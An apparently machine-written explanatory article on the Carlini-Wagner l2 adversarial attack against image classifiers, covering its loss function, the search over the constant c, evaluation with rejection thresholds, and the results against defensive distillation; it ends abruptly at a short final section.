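# Carlini-Wagner l2 attacks and rejection thresholds in measuring adversarial accuracy

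## Adversarial examples, confidence and the option to abstain

The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network mislabel it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the attack for image classifiers and proposed it as a benchmark for defences. The larger the change the attack needs, the more robust the classifier appears to be. The benchmark assumes that the classifier always gives a label, but some classifiers can abstain when their confidence is too low or the input is too far from their training data. An attacker who makes such a classifier abstain has not produced a wrong label, so accuracy under attack needs a new definition and the attack needs a different goal.

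### Logits, confidence and margin

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in two steps. It computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. With z_i for the logit of class i, the formula is

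p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The label is the class with the largest p_i, which is also the class with the largest logit.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the softmax values are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest, 0.84, is the network's confidence, which many papers call the "maximum softmax probability". The logit margin of a class is its own logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, which gives 2 for cat, −2 for dog and −3 for horse. The predicted label changes when another class's margin rises above zero.

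Confidence need not equal the probability of being right, even though it looks like one. Doubling all three logits, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the label or adding any information about the photograph. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) cites earlier work showing that modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match the share of their answers that are right.

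### Small changes and wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines it as a changed input x′ that the classifier mislabels and whose distance from the original x is at most some small number ε. This definition assumes that a change this small cannot turn a cat into a dog, so the correct label should stay the same. Papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original correctly.

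Security is one reason to look for adversarial examples, because a malware author wants a malicious file to pass as harmless. Another is that random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues observe that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas someone searching for it may find it directly.

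Saying that an image has changed "slightly" requires a measure of distance. Let δ be the perturbation, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the changed image and the original, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The l2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the l0 norm is the number of pixels that change. Altering four pixels of a grey-scale image by 0.1 each gives an l2 norm of 0.2, an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l0 norm of 4. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception exactly, but the perturbations can be tiny. The two researchers made Inception v3, a well-known image network, mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

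A targeted attack looks for an input that the model gives one particular wrong label, such as "dog", while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. An untargeted attack can be done by running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the adversarial example closest to the original input. Carlini and Wagner regard the direct untargeted search as a quicker and often less accurate version of this method.

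The attacker usually has white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradients, which show how each logit responds to a small change in each pixel. Carlini and colleagues borrow from cryptography the principle that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how it works. If a classifier can abstain, the attacker also knows the rule for abstaining, because that rule is part of the defence. This assumption favours the attacker, but a classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, and the reverse does not hold. Secrecy may add little protection in any case, since an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

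### Smallest change or fixed budget

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe every gradient-based attack as a compromise between two aims that pull against each other. A larger perturbation allows a more confident mistake; a smaller one leaves the mistake less confident. Attacks fall into two families according to which aim they fix and which they optimise. With C(x) for the label the classifier gives, y for the correct label and L for a measure of how wrong the classifier's output is, the two problems are:

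- **Minimum-norm attack:** find the smallest ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) ≠ y.
- **Fixed-budget attack:** find the δ that makes L(x + δ, y) largest, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Both also require the result to be a valid image, with every pixel still between 0 and 1.

A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each image, and researchers often report the median, the budget at which half the attacks succeed. A fixed-budget attack instead yields a success or failure for each image at one chosen ε. The classifier's adversarial accuracy at that budget is the share of images it still handles correctly.

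The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and a misclassification term, so *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) places it in the minimum-norm family. The paper calls the other family, fixed-budget attacks, "maximum-confidence attacks". A minimum-norm attack that tries to get the cat photograph labelled as dog might end with logits of 2.9 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 1 for horse. Dog then wins by a margin of 0.1, with a confidence of 0.49. A fixed-budget attack with room to go further might end at 2.5, 4.5 and 1, which gives dog a confidence of 0.86. Both results count as mistakes for a classifier that always answers.

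### What a failed attack leaves open

If an attack finds an adversarial example at an l2 distance of 1.2, the smallest distance at which the classifier fails on that image is at most 1.2. A better search might find another at 0.7. If the attack finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist that the search missed. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness. Likewise, an attack that succeeds on 60 of 100 images within the budget shows that adversarial accuracy on those images is at most 40%. A lower bound needs a proof that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Carlini and Wagner judged such proofs substantially harder to carry out in practice, and noted that all attempts up to then had relied on approximations.

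Carlini and Wagner's own paper shows how loose the upper bound can be. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softmax outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks then succeeded against it on 100% of images, finding adversarial examples that the older attacks had missed.

One common way for this to happen is gradient masking, where a defence distorts the gradients that the search follows. The attack stalls, even though there are as many adversarial examples near the image as before. Slowing the search down doesn't add robustness either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares two defences, one that takes an attacker one second to break and one that takes ten, and treats them as equally robust.

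Attacks can also fail because of programming errors. Cinà and colleagues found five such errors while testing 102 attack implementations. Since nobody knows the true smallest distance for a given image, they estimated it using the smallest distance that any of the attacks had found, which is an upper bound.

### The option to abstain

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the theory in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques, and returned to it in 1970. Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Smudged ink makes some errors unavoidable, but a machine makes fewer if it passes doubtful characters to a person.

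Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers if the most likely class, given the observed data, has a probability of at least τ, the rejection threshold. Otherwise it rejects the input. Chow proved that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same number of rejections. The best τ depends on the losses assigned to errors and rejections. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection t. If the top class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better whenever t is less than 1 − p, and the best threshold is τ = 1 − t. For example, if the loss for a rejection is a tenth of the loss for an error, the classifier should answer only when the top class has a probability of at least 90%.

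Rejection also discards correct answers. At a threshold of 0.9, about nine in ten of the inputs that fall just below it would have been classified correctly. In one of Chow's worked examples, two classes overlap over part of their range, and a machine that always answers gets one input in eight wrong. Removing all of those errors means rejecting the whole overlap, which is three inputs in eight, and the machine would have labelled two-thirds of these correctly. As the threshold rises, more correct answers are discarded for each error removed, and Chow remarked that removing the last few errors generally takes excessive rejection.

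Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities and can assign a numerical penalty to a rejection. The penalty is often harder to determine, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), this is why El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped explicit penalties and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage instead.

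Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied that approach to deep networks. A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a rule that accepts or rejects each input. Its coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and its selective risk is the error rate among those. On unperturbed inputs, the clean rejection rate is one minus the coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a trained network's softmax confidence as the score and searched a labelled sample for a threshold that would keep the selective risk below a chosen target with 99.9% probability.

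On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, their network was right 93.5% of the time when it classified every image. With a target of 5% error, it accepted 96.0% of the test images and got 4.9% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it accepted only 78.6% and got 0.9% wrong. These figures imply that it would have labelled roughly three-quarters of the images it rejected at the stricter setting correctly, so the pattern in Chow's toy example also appears with real images. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the network had to reject more images. Keeping the correct label among its top five guesses 98% of the time meant rejecting a little over 40% of them.

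Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) learns to classify and to reject at the same time, whereas earlier methods mostly put a rejection threshold on a network that was already trained. In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) built a system that passes uncertain chest X-rays to a clinician.

### Wrong, but rejected

The discussion so far concerns inputs that nobody has tampered with. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, for instance, covers inputs drawn at random from the same source as the labelled sample, not inputs chosen by an attacker. Abstaining could plausibly help against attackers too, since classifiers tend to have low confidence on inputs that have only just crossed into the wrong class. This is hard to test with an attack built for classifiers that always answer.

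With a rejection threshold of 0.8, the network from the cat example accepts the original photograph, which has a confidence of 0.84. The minimum-norm attack produces the image that the network labels dog with a confidence of 0.49, and the network rejects it. A researcher who ran only this attack would record a successful defence. But the network accepts the image it labels dog with a confidence of 0.86, and if that image is also within the attacker's budget, the network is open to attack. The minimum-norm search could not have found this image, because its objective favours the smallest change that flips the label and does not reward raising the confidence beyond that point.

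Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, make the difference explicit in their loss function for two-class problems. The loss is 1 for an accepted mistake (an input that the classifier labels wrongly and does not reject), some c between 0 and 1/2 for a rejection, and 0 for an accepted correct answer. Their attacker picks the input within the budget that maximizes this loss, and so has to both fool the classifier and avoid rejection. They note that an attack that targets the classifier alone is weaker. An unmodified minimum-norm attack is of that weaker kind, because it measures the distance to the nearest wrong label. For a classifier that can abstain, the relevant distance is to the nearest accepted mistake, which can never be closer and may be much further away.

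## How the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack searches for the smallest perturbation

For an image x and a wrong class t, the targeted version of the minimum-norm problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

Gradient descent can't directly find the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. It works by making small changes that improve a score, but almost every small change leaves the label at "cat", until one flips it to "dog". The label therefore can't be used to choose the next change. The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the label condition with a quantity that varies smoothly with the pixels. It then runs gradient descent repeatedly, each time with a different balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed.

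### From a constraint to a penalty

The idea of a penalty is older than the attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, replaced the label condition with a loss:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p_t, which is large when the network gives the target class a low probability. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the sum with L-BFGS, an optimiser with a version that accepts upper and lower limits on each variable, and repeated the run for different values of c. (They describe looking for the smallest c that produces the target label, but since their c multiplies the distance, the closest adversarial example should come from the largest such c.) They noted that this method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex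 (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). Neural networks are not convex in general, so the result is an approximation.

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty and changed most of what surrounds it. Their l2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

The first entry in f is the highest other logit minus the target's logit, which is the negative of the target's logit margin. The second entry stops f from falling once the target's logit exceeds all others by κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main experiments; a larger value produces more confident mistakes. With κ at 0, f is positive while the target's logit is below the highest other logit and 0 otherwise.

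In the cat example with dog as the target, f is 2 for the original photograph and 0 for both of the altered images that the network labels dog, so the attack selects the closer one, which the network labels with less confidence. For an untargeted search, f becomes the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, again with a floor at −κ.

Moving c from the distance term to the loss term makes no mathematical difference, because dividing the whole objective by c leaves its minimum in the same place. The attack improves on that of Szegedy and colleagues through its choice of the loss f and its handling of the pixel limits. The loss matters a good deal by itself. L-BFGS with cross-entropy failed on a defensively distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner report that it succeeded with their logit loss.

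### One image in a linear model

The role of c is easier to see in a classifier with two classes whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values. The correct class's margin at x + δ is 4 + w·δ, where 4 is the margin on the clean image and w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Suppose that w has length 2 and that the pixel limits don't restrict δ.

Moving directly against w lowers the margin by 2 per unit of distance. Moving perpendicular to w adds length without lowering the margin, so the best perturbation points directly against w. The margin reaches zero at a distance of 4/2 = 2, which is the correct answer to the constrained problem.

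With κ at 0, a perturbation of length r in this direction has the objective

r² + c · max(4 − 2r, 0).

While the margin is positive, the slope of this expression is 2r − 2c, so the minimum lies at r = c for any c up to 2. At c = 1, the minimising perturbation has length 1 and the correct class still leads by 2, so the attack fails. The objective there is 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 4 for leaving the image alone and 4 for going all the way to the boundary. Gradient descent has therefore solved the penalised problem correctly, but c is too small for that problem to have the same solution as the original one.

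| c | Length of the solution | Margin left to the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 |

At c = 2 the solution reaches the boundary where the label flips. The two classes tie there, which counts as a success under Carlini and Wagner's condition f ≤ 0. A larger c doesn't push the solution any further, because f stays at 0 beyond the boundary. Only the distance term still changes there, and minimizing it pulls the solution back towards the original image.

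For a linear model with clean margin m and a weight-difference vector of length s, the smallest c that works is 2m/s². If m is 4 and s is 2, that c is 2, and the boundary is at distance 2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises m to 400 and s to 200, which lowers the smallest working c to 0.02 but leaves the boundary at the same distance. The right c depends on the scale of a network's logits as well as on the image, so the attack has to search for it each time.

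Squaring the distance also changes how the solution depends on c. With plain r in place of r², the slope before the boundary would be 1 − 2c, which doesn't depend on r. The solution would then be 0 for every c below 0.5 and at the boundary for every c above it.

### Too small or too large a constant

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of c on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They ran the attack with values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. When c was below 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded, as the linear example suggests. Above 1, it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples it found were further from the originals, which never happens in the linear model.

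The difference comes from the shape of the network's boundary. In a linear model, the direction that lowers f fastest is the same everywhere and is also the shortest way to the boundary, so even an attack that ignores distance starts in the right direction. In a real network, this direction changes from place to place, and several parts of the boundary may lie within reach. The gradient of the squared distance is zero at the original image, so when c is large the first steps follow f alone. Gradient descent then takes whichever route lowers f fastest and can reach a distant part of the boundary, behavior that Carlini and Wagner call "overly-greedy".

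From there, the distance term should draw the image along the boundary towards a closer point, but when c is large the penalty outweighs it. With c = 100 in the linear example, the slope of the penalty just before the boundary is 200, while the slope of the distance term is only 4. Whenever a step towards the original restores the correct label, the penalty pushes the image back out fifty times as strongly as the distance term pulls it in. On a straight path this only makes the image jitter around the right answer, but along a curved boundary it can leave the search stuck near where it first crossed.

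Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. The code in *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) starts c at 0.001 and multiplies it by 10 after every failure. After the first success, it repeatedly halves the gap between the largest c that failed and the smallest c that worked.

On the linear example, the first four values (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) fail and 10 succeeds. The code then tries 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125, which all succeed, and 1.5625, which fails. It stops there because it tries nine values by default. If each run finds the exact minimum, the four runs after the first success don't improve the result, since every successful c gives the same distance of 2. These extra runs are useful in a real network, where a smaller c often leads to a closer adversarial example.

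The smallest working c is a good choice but not always the best. Carlini and Wagner compared its result with the closest adversarial example that any c produced. The result's distance was within 5% of the smallest distance 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time. The code therefore checks the image after every step of every run and keeps the closest one that has the target label, instead of returning the result from the last successful c.

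### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner chose f by experiment. They compared seven candidate losses, each with three ways of keeping pixels valid, on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each instance they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent per value. The table gives the results for attacks that used the change of variables described below and targeted a random wrong class, which they call the average case. The floor at 0 means that negative values count as 0.

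| Loss | What it penalises | Mean l2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | highest other probability minus p_t, with a floor at 0 | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | a smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | 0.5 − p_t, with a floor at 0 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | a logarithm of p_t | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | highest other logit minus z_t, with a floor at 0 | 3.47 | 100% |
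| f7 | a smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 100% |

The best-performing function, f6, is the same as the f in the final attack when κ is 0. Its mean distance is higher than f2's, but the means cover only successful attacks, and with f2 the attack failed on more than half of the instances, presumably the harder ones. The pattern is stronger when the target is the hardest wrong class for each image. There, f2 has a mean of 2.93 over the 18% of attacks that succeeded, while f6 succeeded on every attack, with a mean of 6.03.

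The most useful comparison is between f2 and f6, which apply the same formula to probabilities and logits respectively. Suppose the target class's logit is 14 below that of its only rival. Its probability is then about one in a million, and raising its logit by 1 adds only about 1.4 millionths. When the two logits are equal, the same increase adds 0.23. A loss built on probabilities is therefore almost flat around a confidently classified image and steep near the boundary, so a value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image is far too large near the boundary.

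Carlini and Wagner's measurements support this explanation. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, they moved in a straight line from each original to its adversarial example. The target's logit changed almost linearly (a correlation above 0.9), so the slope of a logit loss stays roughly constant and a single c can work along the whole path. By contrast, the slope of the probability-based loss rose from about 2⁻²⁰ near the original to about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. When they allowed constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, f4 needed a c of about a million on average.

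The case against cross-entropy is less clear. Carlini and Wagner explain f1's poor performance the same way as f4's, but the standard cross-entropy loss isn't flat near the original. Its slope with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is largest in magnitude when p_t is close to 0. The printed formulas add to the doubt, because f1 as written would push the target's probability down, and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If the intended f5 is −log(2p_t), it equals cross-entropy minus a constant and should have performed exactly like f1, but its result of 3.58 was close to those of the logit losses. The experiment shows clearly that logits beat raw probabilities, but the gap of 4.35 to 3.47 may overstate how badly cross-entropy does.

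The linear example shows one definite drawback of cross-entropy. The loss keeps falling after the label has flipped, because p_t can always get closer to 1, so when c is too large the attack enlarges the perturbation to gain confidence it doesn't need. At c = 10, the minimum is at a distance of about 2.54 with cross-entropy and 2 with the logit loss. Cross-entropy gives 2 only when c is exactly 4. A careful search over c would find that value, but the logit loss gives the right distance for every c from 2 upwards.

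### Keeping the pixels valid

A plain gradient step can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Projection resets any such pixel to the nearest limit after each step. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum between steps, because the optimiser does not account for the reset. Another method leaves the variable free and clips only the copy that goes into f. The variable can then drift so far beyond the limit that small changes no longer affect the clipped image. The gradient of f for that pixel is zero there, so it does not move the pixel back, even if doing so would help.

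The attack instead optimises a new variable w_i for each pixel (unrelated to the weight vector in the linear example) and sets

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. w_i can take any value, so any optimiser will work.

In the experiment, this choice mattered less than the choice of loss. With f6 and random targets, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 4.11 with clipping and 3.41 with projection. Clipping was clearly worse, but projection did slightly better than tanh, the method Carlini and Wagner adopted. The argument for tanh therefore rests more on convenience than on closer adversarial examples.

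The substitution makes pixels that are fully black or white slow to change. No finite w_i gives exactly 0 or 1, so the code first shrinks the pixel range by a tiny factor. A black pixel then starts at a w_i of about −7.6, where tanh is nearly flat, and w_i has to reach about −3 before the pixel's brightness rises by a quarter of one per cent of the full range. At the code's default learning rate of 0.01, this can take hundreds of steps. MNIST images are mostly black, so a short run may leave much of the image hardly changed.

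### The optimiser and its starting point

Carlini and Wagner use Adam for the descent, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each variable separately. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally close adversarial examples, but Adam found them much faster. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps, although in 92% of cases it came within 5% of the best result in the first 1,000.

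None of these optimisers guarantees the smallest perturbation. Descent can settle in a local minimum, and running it longer from the same starting point won't necessarily get it out. The paper's attack therefore restarts from several random points near the original, drawn from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example so far. The ball shrinks as the attack finds closer examples.

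Carlini's code leaves this out. It starts every run at the original image and changes only c between runs. Someone who runs the code unmodified therefore uses a weaker search than the paper describes, and might report a larger distance for the same network.

More recent work suggests that extra starts are worth the added computation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several newer minimum-norm attacks and used a greedy procedure to divide a fixed number of passes through the network among them. In the largest l2 combination, the procedure allocated 4,000 of the 12,000 passes to random restarts, 4,700 to runs aimed at particular wrong classes, and the remaining 3,300 to plain untargeted runs. The Carlini-Wagner attack wasn't among the candidates, but its descent has the same problem of local dips.

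### Rounding to whole pixel values

The attack searches over continuous brightness values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attack rounds at the end. Rounding can undo a small perturbation, because it removes any change of less than half a step, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rounding can undo the attack on large images. Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes images with 268,203 values (299 by 299 pixels in three colours). The untargeted l2 attack changed these images by an average l2 distance of 0.32. If that change were spread evenly, each value would move by about 0.0006, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Actual perturbations are uneven, so some of the change survives, but the label may well flip back.

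When rounding spoils an adversarial example, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed, and their success rates count only images that are valid after rounding. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, which mattered less for attacks that changed every pixel by 10% because it hardly affects a change that large.

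### The algorithm in order

The steps below follow Carlini's code, with the restarts and the rounding added from the paper.

1. Take an image x, a target class t and κ = 0. Convert each pixel to its tanh variable w_i.
2. Set c to 0.001. Set the lower limit for c to 0 and leave the upper limit open.
3. Reset Adam and start from the original image. For a restart, begin from a random point near it instead.
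4. Convert the variables back into an image, compute its logits, and evaluate ‖δ‖² + c · f.
5. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every w_i and let Adam take one step.
6. If the network gives the current image the label t, and the image is closer to x than any earlier success, store it.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until Adam has taken 10,000 steps. Continue after the first success, because later steps may bring the image closer.
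8. If the run produced a success, make c the new upper limit. Otherwise make it the new lower limit.
9. Choose the next c. If no run has succeeded yet, multiply c by 10; otherwise take the midpoint of the two limits.
10. Return to step 3 until nine values of c have had their turn.
11. Round the closest stored image to whole pixel values, and repair it if the label has changed.

The attack returns the length of the stored perturbation as the distance for this image and target. If no run succeeded, it returns no distance.

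### The price of searching for c

Nine runs of 10,000 steps total 90,000 steps for one image and one target, and the 20 runs of the design experiment total 200,000. Carlini and Wagner considered this acceptable because no attack took longer than a few minutes per image. However, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the number of iterations as impractical for adversarial training, in which a network learns from new adversarial examples throughout training.

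Software libraries often shorten the search. The version from Baidu (2019) defaults to five values of c with 1,000 steps each, and stops a run early if the objective has barely moved over a tenth of its steps. The ARES library from thu-ml defaults to four values with 200 steps each, 800 in total. To compensate, it uses a learning rate of 0.2, twenty times the one in Carlini's code, although according to a comment there, larger rates converge faster to less accurate results. Two researchers can therefore both report using "the Carlini-Wagner attack" even if one ran it for more than a hundred times as many steps as the other.

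*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists the Carlini-Wagner attack among those whose internal tuning gives them an unfair advantage when computation is unlimited. Its AttackBench benchmark allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes in total through the network, including those used in the search for c. Limiting the number of steps would not have equalized computation, because one implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack computes the gradients of the two competing logits separately and so needs two backward passes per step.

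Newer minimum-norm attacks can avoid the repeated runs. Scionis and colleagues' APGD_min, for example, has no constant c. It limits the perturbation to a radius that shrinks after each success and grows after each failure, so a single run finds the boundary and closes in on it.

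## From smallest distances to an accuracy figure

The Carlini-Wagner attack returns a distance for each image, but papers usually report robustness as one accuracy figure for a whole test set at a given budget. With a budget of ε, an attacker can change the label of every image whose distance is ε or less, so adversarial accuracy is the share of images with a distance greater than ε. An image that the classifier mislabels without any attack has a distance of 0.

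Take the linear model from before, where each unit of distance lowers the margin by 2, and five images that it labels correctly.

| Clean margin | Smallest distance | Still correct at budget 1? | Still correct at budget 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | no | no |
| 3 | 1.5 | yes | no |
| 4 | 2 | yes | no |
| 6 | 3 | yes | yes |

Adversarial accuracy is 60% at a budget of 1 and 20% at a budget of 2.5. Plotted against the budget, accuracy forms a staircase that starts at 100% and drops by 20 points at each of the five distances. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) calls this a robustness evaluation curve. Its formula counts an attack as successful only if the distance is strictly below the budget ε, which would give 80% at a budget of 1. Distances exactly equal to the budget should be rare with real images.

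A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point on the curve. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* prefers minimum-norm attacks for this reason, since a single run gives the accuracy at any budget. However, the search is harder. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding the smallest perturbation is equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε. Overestimated distances also raise the curve, so the measured accuracy may be well above the true accuracy.

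### Means, medians and success rates

The five distances have a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.5. A second classifier with distances of 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 has the same mean and median. At a budget of 1, the second classifier gets all five images right and the first gets three. At a budget of 2.5, the second gets none right and the first gets one. Which classifier is more robust depends on the budget, and neither the mean nor the median shows this.

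The mean distance equals the area under the curve, because each image adds a strip one-fifth high and as long as its distance. It therefore weights all budgets equally, including any too large to be of interest.

As with the f2 loss, a mean over only the successful attacks can improve when the attack gets worse. If the attack had failed on the fifth image, the mean would have fallen from 1.6 to 1.25. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* contains another example. On MNIST, with the hardest wrong class as the target, a 100-step version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had a mean distance of 2.61, close to the full attack's 2.54. But the short version succeeded on only 31.7% of the images, while the full attack succeeded on all of them. A median avoids this problem if it counts each failure as an infinite distance.

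With no limit on distance, the attack success rate is 100% for both of the classifiers above. This rate doesn't measure robustness, because an attacker who may change an image as much as they like can simply replace the cat with a dog. Cinà and colleagues use it to check whether an attack is working properly, since a rate below 100% indicates a problem with the attack.

### The comparison with DeepFool

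When Carlini and Wagner published their attack, one of the main l2 alternatives was DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, calculates the shortest step to the boundary, and takes it. It repeats this from each new position until the label changes. In the two-class linear example, its first step would reach the boundary.

The 2017 version of Carlini and Wagner's paper gives these mean l2 distances, with both attacks succeeding on every image:

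| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

Carlini and Wagner got their figures by running the attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, they tried 100 randomly chosen classes instead of all 999.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* later reported the opposite order on the same ImageNet network, Inception v3, with a mean l2 distance of 0.38 for DeepFool and 0.47 for Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool's median was also lower (0.27 against 0.40). Because the median counted failures, the 1.5% of images on which DeepFool failed don't explain the reversal. The later test used different code for both attacks and ran Carlini-Wagner as a direct untargeted search. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner still found smaller distances, and DeepFool failed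 on about a quarter of the images. Carlini-Wagner's 2017 advantage on ImageNet therefore seems to depend at least partly on the implementations.

### Why earlier attacks failed on distilled networks

Defensive distillation was the main test case for the new attack. Both of its networks train with a modified softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before taking exponentials. Carlini and Wagner used T = 100. After training, the second network goes back to the ordinary softmax, but it has learned to produce logits about 100 times larger to make up for the division. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one.

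Logits this large break any attack that computes its gradients through the softmax probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 100 in the linear example raises the margin from 4 to 400, which gives the wrong class a probability p of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so both p and its slope, p(1 − p), round to 0. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and the attack has no direction to move in, although the boundary is still at a distance of 2.

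Carlini and Wagner conclude that DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack both failed because of this vanishing gradient. Dividing the logits by T again before the softmax restores the gradient for L-BFGS. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

The table gives the mean distances at which their own attack succeeded, for the easiest wrong class and for a random one.

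| Dataset and target | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest class | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, random class | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest class | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, random class | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value, and described their l2 attack as performing slightly worse against it. That description fits MNIST, where distances grew by a quarter, but on CIFAR-10 they roughly doubled. The success rate doesn't reflect these increases because it is 100% in every row. The distilled CIFAR-10 network is still far from robust, because a distance of 0.36, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

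Their test of the temperature is stronger evidence against the defence. The original distillation paper found that an older attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the mean distance to the adversarial examples. Raising the temperature made the older attack fail without moving the decision boundary further from the inputs.

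### Three later ways to search

On MNIST, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* found that the best value of c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a ratio of about 65,000 to 1. Like APGD_min, three later minimum-norm attacks need only one run.

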